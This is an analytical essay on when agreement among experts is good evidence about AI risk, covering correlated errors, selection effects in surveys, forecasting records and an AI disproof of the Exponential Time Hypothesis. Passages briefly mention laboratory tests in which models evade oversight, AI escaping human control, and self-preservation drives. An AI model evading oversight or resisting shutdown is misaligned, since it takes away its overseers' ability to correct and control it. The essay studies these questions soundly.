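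For the 51 judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority's accuracy also falls, from 93% to roughly 73% at r = 0.1 and roughly 65% at r = 0.3. The two lower figures are approximate because the formula describes averages of numbers, not votes.

Nobody knows the correlation among AI experts' errors about catastrophe, because measuring it requires questions with known answers, so the values 0.1 and 0.3 are only illustrations. But there are reasons to doubt that it is close to zero. Saeri and colleagues took their 24 categories of risk from a synthesis of 74 earlier frameworks. Sharing categories makes the experts' answers comparable, but the panel's ratings would probably leave out anything the 74 frameworks overlooked. First-round answers, given before any feedback, would be better to use as separate pieces of evidence.

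### What a follower adds

The formula treats dependence as a matter of degree. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered the extreme case, a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. He called such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector". A layperson who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing about the truth from hearing that a follower shares it, because the follower would share it whether or not it was true. Goldman argued that a second opinion adds evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

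Suppose a guru is right 80% of the time, so the guru's opinion moves a layperson from even odds that a claim is true to 4 to 1. A thousand followers who always agree with the guru leave the odds at 4 to 1. Now suppose a colleague reads the guru's arguments and endorses 90% of the opinions that are right and 60% of those that are wrong. The colleague accepts most of the guru's opinions, including most of the mistaken ones, but an endorsement still raises the odds to 6 to 1, because it multiplies them by 0.9/0.6.

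David Coady replied in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that the agreement of a follower who believes everything an authority says may still be evidence, because followers choose whom to follow. If people have some ability to spot a reliable authority, a large following is some evidence that the authority is reliable. The strength of that evidence depends on how the followers chose. Students who picked a supervisor for a string of correct predictions provide stronger evidence than students who picked the one with the most grant money.

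Jennifer Lackey made a different reply in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013). She pointed out that people can rely on a source while still monitoring it, checking it against what else they know and being ready to reject it. She calls this autonomous dependence, and thinks that someone who repeated a source uncritically would hardly qualify as an expert. Two scientists who use the same dataset may each have checked it for faults, and each would have reported any they found.

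Both replies are persuasive against the slogan that dependent experts add nothing, but they give less support to the idea that many such experts are much better evidence than a few. Most people with a view on whether advanced AI would resist human control have not run experiments on it but have read the papers of the few who have. If ten careful readers find no flaw in a paper, that is better evidence that the paper is sound than if only one has checked it. But a flaw that all ten missed is probably one that readers with their training tend to miss, so an eleventh reader adds less than the tenth did.

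### When knowledge is the best explanation

Aviezer Tucker proposed in *The Epistemic Significance of Consensus* (2003) to ask what best explains the agreement, as an alternative to counting opinions. People may agree because they know something, but also because they were pressured, because the belief serves a shared interest, or because they share a prejudice. Tucker thinks knowledge is likely to be the best explanation when the group is large, free from coercion and "uniquely heterogeneous", meaning so varied that its members have little in common except the knowledge that could have produced the belief.

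Boaz Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) gives three conditions for treating agreement as evidence that a claim is true. First, the agreement should rest on varied evidence, from several lines of research that seem to point the same way. Second, the researchers should mean the same thing by their terms and apply the same standards of evidence, which Miller calls social calibration. This ensures that they have all accepted the same claim. Third, the agreement should extend across people with different backgrounds and interests, for example in both public and private employment, because this makes it less likely that an interest or prejudice explains the agreement.

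In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), Peter Vickers proposes a test that outsiders can apply without judging the evidence themselves. He counts a claim as safe from being overturned if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would state it as a fact without hedging, and if their community is large, international and diverse. He thinks scientists are so argumentative that such a community would not reach 95% unless the evidence were overwhelming.

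These accounts give quite different results for two claims about AI. The first, which is narrow and has been measured, is that AI models can reach gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The second is that AI could escape human control.

The Olympiad claim does well on every account. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level scores in July 2025, and each had good reason to expose a false report by the other. People who fear AI and people who dismiss those fears both accept the result, so a shared attitude toward AI doesn't explain the agreement. The marking standards are older than the technology, and mathematicians can check the written proofs line by line. A poll would probably pass Vickers's 95% threshold, but few people would need one because the proofs are better evidence.

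The claim that "AI could escape human control" has difficulty meeting Miller's requirement of shared standards because its wording is ambiguous. "Could" may mean that no known fact rules out an escape, or that one has a one in ten chance of happening by 2050. "Escape" may mean that a program copies itself to an outside server for an hour, or that people permanently lose the ability to switch it off. The evidence comes in several kinds, including theoretical arguments about why a system with goals would resist being shut down and laboratory tests in which models evade oversight. But researchers often design the tests to produce the situations that the theory describes, so the two are not fully independent.

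The claim does better on social diversity, because researchers at AI companies accept some version of it even though a company has an obvious reason to deny that its product is dangerous. Critics answer that talk of danger also makes a product sound powerful, and people who already fear AI are more likely to study its risks. Industry money also complicates Tucker's account. Bommasani acknowledges that the NeurIPS conference depends heavily on industry funding and that companies have clear interests in AI policy. He thinks the conference can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review.

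Whether the claim passes Vickers's test depends heavily on its wording. If it means only that nothing known rules out a loss of control, 95% of researchers might well accept it, but it would give a government little reason to take any particular action. If it means that a loss of control is likely, forecasters disagree far too widely for it to pass.

### A trusted assumption that turned out false

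AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is a hard case from computer science. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which the journalist 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, explains with on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its named position. The question is whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so ten switches have about a thousand settings, and a few hundred switches have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe.

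Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of switches. If they are right, a clever algorithm might slow this exponential growth but could never escape it.

There is better evidence that researchers relied on the hypothesis than that they believed it. Hundreds of papers took it as a premise, according to *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. But a theorist can prove that something follows from a hypothesis without accepting the hypothesis. Bill Gasarch has polled the field about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The blog post *predicting when pnp is resolved* (2019) describes the data on other problems as "scant".

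Specialists' writing suggests that confidence in the Exponential Time Hypothesis was widespread but uneven. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, a 2016 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in a stronger version of the hypothesis or in some other assumptions, but that a disproof in the near future was unlikely. Ryan Williams, another leading theorist, gave only an 80% chance that P and NP differ. The hypothesis implies that they do, so Williams could not consistently have given it more than 80% either. Fortnow thought the chance that P and NP are equal was close to zero rather than 20%. According to 新智元, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck called the refutation the biggest surprise he had seen in 20 years.

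The belief rested mostly on the fact that nobody had found a fast enough algorithm. A famous cartoon in a 1979 textbook by Michael Garey and David Johnson illustrates the same reasoning for a whole family of hard problems. As Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) describes it, an employee cannot prove to the boss that a problem has no quick solution, but can point to a crowd of famous computer scientists who have also failed to find one.

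Researchers had improved on trying all 2ⁿ settings for 3-SAT. Williams's slides, *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, list a 1997 method whose running time grows roughly as 2 to the power 2n/3, which is much better but still exponential. The hypothesis also implied that many other problems were hard, such as finding a large group of mutual friends in a network. A fast enough algorithm for any of them would have refuted the hypothesis, and nobody had found one, so it appeared to have passed many tests. But each test was another failed search by people with much the same training and tools. This is a weakness in Miller's condition of varied evidence, because lines of research can look separate and share a blind spot.

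It was reasonable to treat failed searches as evidence. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, warned that there can be "too much skepticism in science" and thought that researchers should not discard all evidence that falls short of a proof. A failed search is stronger evidence when it had a better chance of succeeding. If a fast algorithm exists and each of 100 researchers has an independent 2% chance of finding it, all of them would fail only 13% of the time. Their failure would therefore raise an observer's confidence that no such algorithm exists from 50% to 88%.

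If there is also a 50% chance that the algorithm needs an idea nobody in the field would think of, all 100 would fail 57% of the time even when the algorithm exists. Their failure should then leave the observer only 64% confident that it doesn't exist, and a million failures could not raise that confidence above 67%. Extra people do not help with a difficulty they all share, which is also why the effective number of judges is limited.

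OpenAI's algorithm runs in a time whose exponent grows as n log log n/√(log n), according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). That exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive constant c, which the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) ruled out. A computer-checked proof confirms a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic released its own refutation, and researchers Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali quickly posted simpler proofs. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another simplification a month later. People understood the idea well enough to simplify it within days, although they had failed to find it in 27 years.

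The experts were wrong about the exact claim, but anyone who followed their advice in practice would have lost nothing so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm is better than trying every setting only if the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The consequences people had drawn from the hypothesis have lost their support, but Computational Complexity adds that they are not automatically false.

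One spectacular failure is also weak evidence of how often experts fail. Fortnow made this point in *NP is Hard* (Computational Complexity, 2018), replying to colleagues who cited past surprises as a reason to doubt that P and NP differ. He compared them to someone who expects to win the lottery because other people have won, and wrote that the field had seen no surprise on that scale since the early 1990s. In November 2026, AI also proved two well-known conjectures in the same area, and both results were what the field expected.

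- Leslie Valiant's VP ≠ VNP conjecture is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes it as a "warmup" for that problem since the late 1970s.
- A conjecture about quantum computers ruled out a class of speedups that most researchers had not believed in anyway, according to Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, whose author was one of the two people who posed it.

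Two out of three is no basis for a general success rate, but it is a better guide than the one failure.

Some agreement about AI, like the belief in the Exponential Time Hypothesis, rests on something not having been found. When experts say that no method can reliably control a system much more capable than people, they are partly reporting that nobody has found one. Other experts say that such a system will stay under control because none has escaped. In both cases, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the search was to find something if it was there, and on whether everyone searched in the same places.

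### The forecasting record on AI

Scoring AI experts' predictions is a more direct way to learn whether they are reliable. The largest attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, with incentives both to forecast accurately and to write reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

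Months of arguing with each other did little to bring the experts and superforecasters closer together. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, almost an eightfold difference, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work.

A government that had consulted only the superforecasters would have heard a figure well below 1%, with plenty of support. In their introduction, Saeri and colleagues give the tournament's estimate as roughly 3%, which is the experts' median, and omit the superforecasters' median.

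By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the organisers scored the forecasts on them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Four of these questions were about AI performance. The MATH benchmark consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

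| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions, the superforecasters by more. Correlated forecasters tend to err in the same direction, as these did, and averaging the two groups would not have removed the error. However, the four questions all concern one fast-moving technology, so they are not separate tests. Someone who expected slow progress would probably have missed them all.

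On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts may have done better on AI and worse on climate technology because experts expect faster progress in the technologies they study than outsiders do. This is only a guess from a handful of questions, but if it is right, the experts' forecasts on AI were better partly because they were generally optimistic and AI happened to progress quickly.

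Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Such questions favor people who expect continuity. They provide little evidence about who would foresee a sharp break, which is what people who fear an AI catastrophe are predicting.

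The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which could not have happened if everyone had made identical errors. So agreement among forecasters is some evidence on near-term questions of this kind, although even the median was no more accurate than extending the trend.

The correlations between participants' near-term accuracy scores and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped to use near-term accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust. The scores are noisy because they are based on only 38 questions, so a weak relationship could have gone undetected. But a policymaker cannot use these results to choose between the estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

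The two kinds of question also require different skills. Forecasting a benchmark score requires a sense of how fast models improve. Estimating the chance of extinction also requires a view on whether very capable systems would pursue harmful goals, whether people would notice in time and whether governments would respond. Someone could have predicted the Olympiad result exactly and still be badly wrong about those further questions.

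The near-term results are relevant to long-run estimates that depend on the pace of progress. A superforecaster who gave a low risk of extinction mainly because powerful AI seemed far off now has a reason to raise that estimate, but one who gave the same figure because people would keep such systems under control has much less reason to. The medians do not show which reason a forecaster had, so the written reasons are more useful here than the numbers.

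The extinction estimates themselves are almost impossible to score. If humanity survives to 2100, both groups will have given a high probability to what happened, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to compare the estimates. The experts' median implies about three extinctions in a hundred centuries like this one, and the superforecasters' median implies fewer than one, but there is only one century to observe. Some critics conclude that such figures are too unreliable for policy.

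The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking) exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%. If he has, it would be the superforecasters' second large miss on the speed of AI, but it would not show whether people can keep control of what they have built.

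## Panels of experts who chose the field themselves

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median expert thought human extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. The experts may have known something the superforecasters did not, but people who already feared AI may also have been more likely to make a career of studying its dangers. In that case, much of the gap existed before they began studying the subject.

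That would be a selection effect, and it can arise at four stages. A person has to enter the field, someone has to count them as an expert, the panel's organisers have to invite them, and they have to reply. At each stage, people with one opinion may get through more often than people with another.

Nearly all experts chose their field, which is usually no reason to doubt them. People can become cardiologists without holding any controversial belief about the heart. Homeopaths, by contrast, mostly take up homeopathy because they already think it works, so a poll in which 95% of them endorse it is very weak evidence that it does. Research on AI risk probably falls between the two. Some people enter it because they fear AI, others because the problems are interesting or because there was a job.

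### How one in five becomes seven in ten

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI researchers are very worried about AI, and that 10% of the worried researchers become governance specialists, compared with 1% of the other 800. The specialists would then include 20 worried researchers and eight others. A survey would find 71% of specialists very worried, compared with 20% of all researchers, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

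Odds give the same result. Among all the researchers, the odds that someone is worried are 200 to 800, or 0.25 to 1. Worried researchers are ten times as likely to enter the specialty, so the odds among specialists are 2.5 to 1. Each later stage multiplies the odds again. The table continues the example with invented rates.

| Stage | Worried people who get through | Others who get through | Odds afterwards | Share worried |
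|---|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers | | | 0.25 to 1 | 20% |
| Entering the field | 10% | 1% | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| Counting as an expert | 60% | 50% | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Getting an invitation | 45% | 30% | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| Replying | 20% | 10% | 9 to 1 | 90% |

The differences at the last three stages could arise without anyone intending to bias the panel. A rule that requires publications on AI risk favours people who thought the subject worth writing about. Organisers who ask participants to nominate colleagues, as Saeri and colleagues did, will often reach people who think alike. Someone who finds the subject silly is likely to ignore the invitation. Selection can also work in the other direction, for example if companies discourage worried employees from answering surveys.

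Anyone who knew the rates could calculate the original 20% from the survey. Without the rates, a figure of 71% or 90% is compatible with almost any level of concern among researchers in general.

The worried specialists in this example may still be right, and may have excellent arguments. The calculation shows only that the 71% is no better as evidence than the 20% it came from. Rejecting the specialists' arguments because of how they entered the field would be a different mistake, since who makes an argument doesn't affect how good it is.

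### Concern as a result of study

Many people in the field would explain the 71% differently, by saying that studying the subject causes concern. Suppose that worry has no influence on who becomes a specialist. Of the 28 who do, six are already very worried, roughly the same proportion as among researchers in general, and 14 of the other 22 become worried through their work. A survey again finds that 20 of the 28 are worried, but in this case the result is some evidence that the concern is justified, because people changed their minds after looking closely at the question.

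Specialists who changed their views after entering the field may not have done so for good reasons. They acquired colleagues, supervisors and funders, and it is easier to agree with these people than to argue with them. Even proof that specialists became worried after entering would not show whether they had learned something or merely fitted in.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on the link between familiarity and concern. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 responses (about 10%). Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for four of the statements.

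| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Field also asked how well people knew AI safety terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, like staying switched on. Some 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving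 AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field concludes that some scepticism about AI safety may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That may be true, but the survey can't show it. People who were already worried had more reason to read the literature and learn its vocabulary, which would also produce a correlation between familiarity and concern.

The correlation is also small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers, and a handful of people could have produced much of it. The shares Field gives for each profession are consistent with a total of 86 people, eight of them safety researchers. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so the average of 1.57 probably comes from seven people. If one of them had answered 5 instead of 1, the average would have been 2.14.

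Suppose those seven rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence two points higher on the five-point scale than everyone else did. By a rough calculation, this would produce a correlation of about −0.16 even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the other respondents. A correlation among academics alone would be more informative, because it would not depend on the difference between the professions.

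Most of the safety researchers came through the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which funded the study and where Field was working. The fellowship chooses its members, so these seven or eight people had been through an additional selection and had probably read many of the same things. They may be typical of safety researchers, but the survey could not establish that.

Although 63% of respondents barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI, which is much of what the idea predicts. At least some respondents must therefore have accepted the idea without knowing the term well.

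A sceptic could also reverse Field's explanation. The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts, such as Markov random fields, a way of representing how variables depend on one another. By the same reasoning, people would fear AI because they don't know enough about how it works. A survey that asked everyone only once gives little support to either explanation.

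### Data that could separate the explanations

In both invented examples, a single survey finds that 20 of 28 specialists are worried. Surveying the same 28 people before they entered the field would have distinguished the examples, because 20 were already worried in one and six in the other. So researchers could question a large group of students about AI at the start of their degrees and again some years later, whatever careers they had chosen. They would have to include people who entered the field and left, since a specialist who stops believing in the danger has less reason to stay.

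A fellowship with more good applicants than places could choose among them by lot and later compare how concerned the winners and losers are about AI risk. The two groups would have started with similar views on average, so any later difference would be an effect of the fellowship. The comparison would not separate the effect of the arguments from that of the friends and the salary.

Field tried to isolate the effect of the arguments by randomly assigning each respondent one of four passages to read. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show that the passages had any effect.

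Field takes the small shifts as support for the view that experts hold robust, coherent worldviews and find them difficult to revise. A simpler explanation is that the experiment was too small, since only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage. A study using only the final answers would need about 250 readers per passage to reliably detect a difference of 0.3 points between two passages, though using the earlier answers as well would reduce that number. Reading an excerpt for five minutes is also a poor test of whether years of study changed the specialists' minds.

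A larger version could add deliberately flawed arguments for concern. If readers found these as persuasive as the sound ones, a rise in their concern after reading would be poor evidence that they had learned anything.

### Machine learning researchers

Ordinary AI researchers also chose their field, so replacing the worried specialists with them does not make a panel neutral. A student who thought AI likely to cause a catastrophe might have avoided the field, and a researcher who came to think so might have left. Those who remain have careers, and sometimes shares, that depend on AI's success.

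In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Of these, 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of all respondents gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. If self-selection into the field made this group less worried, these answers are more striking than similar ones from risk specialists.

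Surveys by the Pew Research Center give a much more optimistic impression of expert opinion. Robert Wiblin interviewed Eileen Yam, who directs the centre's research on science and society, about the surveys, and his summary describes a "night and day" gap between a wary public and deeply optimistic AI insiders. Neither the optimism of these insiders nor the worry of Field's safety researchers shows that knowing more about AI makes people less or more afraid of it, because each is the outlook of only one group.

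Grace and colleagues' respondents underestimated AI's progress in at least one area, mathematics. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving long-standing open problems in mathematics within 27 years. AI did both within about three years, as its proof of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 shows. People who work on AI might be suspected of exaggerating its progress to make their work look important, but that motive cannot explain an error in this direction.

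The choice of question affected the survey's forecasts more than selection did. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The organisers assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the 69-year gap.

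Respondents were also randomly assigned one of two versions of the question, which differed only in form. Those given fixed probabilities and asked for dates put a 50% chance of machines mastering every task 17 years away. For those given fixed dates and asked for probabilities, the figure was 34 years.

Who was surveyed mattered somewhat. Respondents who had taken their first degrees in Asia expected machines to master every task 11 years sooner than the others, so a survey with more of them would have produced an earlier date. But expanding the survey from two publication venues in 2022 to six in 2023 had no notable effect on opinion. This is mildly reassuring about the choice of venues, though researchers at all six had chosen a career in AI.

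### Staff of an AI company

Employees of an AI company are a more selected group than academics, because they chose to work at that company and it chose to hire them. In August 2026, Anthropic asked its staff and a sample of US adults many of the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) reports that 91% of the responding staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the responding staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

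Some of the gap may come from differences in how the two surveys worked. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, 1,334 employees from all departments answered an internal poll, and the researchers did not weight the results. The 10,980 adults came from an online panel that people join voluntarily, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the population. The adults could also answer "don't know", while employees could only skip a question. Between 12% and 21% of adults chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis left those answers out. If the Nobel question fell within that range, only 31% to 34% of all the adults who saw it said yes.

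Not all the staff replied, either. Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees in November, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). If the number was similar in August, only about a quarter of the staff took part. These details matter for the exact figures, but they can't alone explain a difference of 52 percentage points.

The public also lacked some of the reasons the staff had for their expectations. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents, which carry out tasks largely by themselves, were working six hours at the company for every hour an employee worked. Output per person rose, and individual employees produced more over time as they adopted new tools. Someone who has watched this happen could reasonably expect more from AI than someone who uses a chatbot for everyday tasks.

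Sacher and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. Among Anthropic staff, 59% said AI cut the time for a task it suits to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. But the two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do, and they should have differed there too if experience of better AI were the whole explanation. Staff may have seen the models improve faster than outsiders can see, or people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to apply for jobs at Anthropic.

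Wilmers and colleagues tracked output, but the company could track expectations in the same way. It could ask people what they expect when they accept a job and again a year later, and ask people who turned a job down the same questions. If those who accepted expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 on their first day, their experience at the company would not explain that expectation.

The staff also had a financial interest in the answer. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November and, according to Nolan, was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day of trading. Employees who own shares gain if investors expect rapid progress, so they may find the idea of rapid progress more attractive, even in a poll that investors were not expected to act on.

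Departures also change the average. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in alarm in September after three years there. Suppose a team of 100 has 30 very worried members, and ten of those 30 resign. The worried share falls from 30% to 22%, so a survey would show growing confidence even though nobody had changed their mind.

### Money and friendships in AI safety

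The entry rates in the selection model depend partly on who pays for the work. If a new grant scheme doubled the rate at which worried researchers became specialists, from 10% to 20%, there would be 40 worried specialists and eight others. The worried share would rise from 71% to 83% without the funders changing anyone's opinion or paying for a biased study.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argued in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that much of the field belongs to a single community, which grew out of groups interested in effective altruism and in threats to humanity's survival. Effective altruists try to work out from evidence how their money and careers can help others most, and many of them came to see AI as one of the most neglected risks. Ahmed and colleagues wrote that the community sustains itself through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research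 and prize competitions. These activities affect who enters the field and how independent they are, since the same network can recruit people, supply their reading and pay their salaries.

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, chiefly because they thought OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough, according to former employees who spoke to Nolan. Most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, and many came from effective altruism. A panel with one member from Anthropic, one from a safety charity and one from a university might look varied even if all three had the same background.

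People in the field can reply that they disagree despite their common background. Nolan reports that prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before it went public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that the company is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day of the share sale, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI by themselves. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company wants to show that careful development can succeed commercially, so that its rivals compete on safety too.

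The dispute is good evidence that the community does not enforce one opinion about Anthropic, but weaker evidence that members formed their views of the danger independently, because the two sides still largely agree about the danger. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", though companies also list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this warning should not count for much. The former allies disagree about whether a company that believes the technology is this dangerous should be building it.

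Researchers who take the community's money can also reasonably answer that someone has to fund work on AI risk, and people who consider the risk negligible will rarely volunteer. The alternative is often money from AI companies, which have interests of their own. These are good reasons to accept the grants, but they don't make the recipients' opinions more independent.

### Agreement between groups with different leanings

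Every group of experts has been selected in some way, so there is probably no neutral one to find. A more practical approach is to compare groups whose selection would push their views in different directions.

Suppose a panel of people inclined to worry would endorse some warning about AI 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Their endorsement multiplies the odds that the warning is true by only 1.5. A panel of people who build AI might endorse the same warning 50% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so their endorsement multiplies the odds by five. If the panels' errors are independent, someone who started at even odds should be 88% confident after both endorse the warning. A second panel of worried people who had read the same papers as the first would add much less.

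In Field's survey, safety researchers, academics and industry staff disagreed about whether catastrophic risks are overstated, but on average all three groups thought that technical researchers should be concerned about them. All three also rejected the claim that safety work wastes time. Industry respondents rejected it most firmly, even though they might have had the most reason to resent such work. However, only about 14 respondents worked in industry, and people in every group who dislike the subject may have ignored the survey email.

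Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level offer a better comparison, because superforecasters qualify by their forecasting record and need no particular interest in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026 and published the results in June, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile, those better than nine in ten of their colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

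AI experts may expect fast progress because people who expect it are drawn to the field, but that cannot explain why superforecasters gave a slightly earlier date. Agreement between these two groups is therefore better evidence than agreement between two panels of AI experts would have been. The two groups could still share an error, since superforecasters read what AI experts write, and in the tournament both groups had underestimated AI's progress.

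Asking forecasters to assume that the milestone arrives this century can also hide disagreement about whether it will. Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that it arrives by 2100, and another thinks there is a 40% chance. If both give 2050 as their median date, assuming it arrives by 2100, their answers will be the same even though the first thinks there is a 45% chance of it by 2050 and the second thinks there is a 20% chance.

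The milestone is also demanding, because an AI that outperformed nearly every lawyer and accountant but only an average psychotherapist would not meet it. Anthropic's staff were considering a single Nobel-level discovery, so their confidence about 2030 is compatible with a date near 2050 for the much broader milestone.

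## Value judgments inside estimates of risk

A question about AI risk can seem to ask only for facts but still require a value judgment. To say how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2030, an expert has to forecast what will happen and decide which outcomes are bad enough to count. If the expert reports only a percentage, other people can't separate the forecast from that decision.

### What counts as a catastrophe

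Saeri and colleagues gave their panel a five-level severity scale covering ten areas of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. The table shows three of these areas at the three highest levels. The last column divides the smallest financial loss at each level by the smallest number of deaths, assuming the "severe" level starts at 100 deaths.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Loss per death |
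|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | $1 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | $1 million |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | $100,000 |

If outcomes at the threshold of the same level are equally bad, the scale implies a price of $100,000 per death in a catastrophe and $1 million per death in smaller disasters. The researchers did not set out to price lives. Each level covers a wide range, so two outcomes on the same level need not be equally bad, but the headline probabilities count them as the same.

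US government agencies openly set a price on reducing the risk of death. The EPA, the country's environmental regulator, explains the idea with a group of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to cut their risk of dying in the next year by one in 100,000. On average, the group would avoid one death for a total of $10 million, which is the value of a statistical life in this example. It does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

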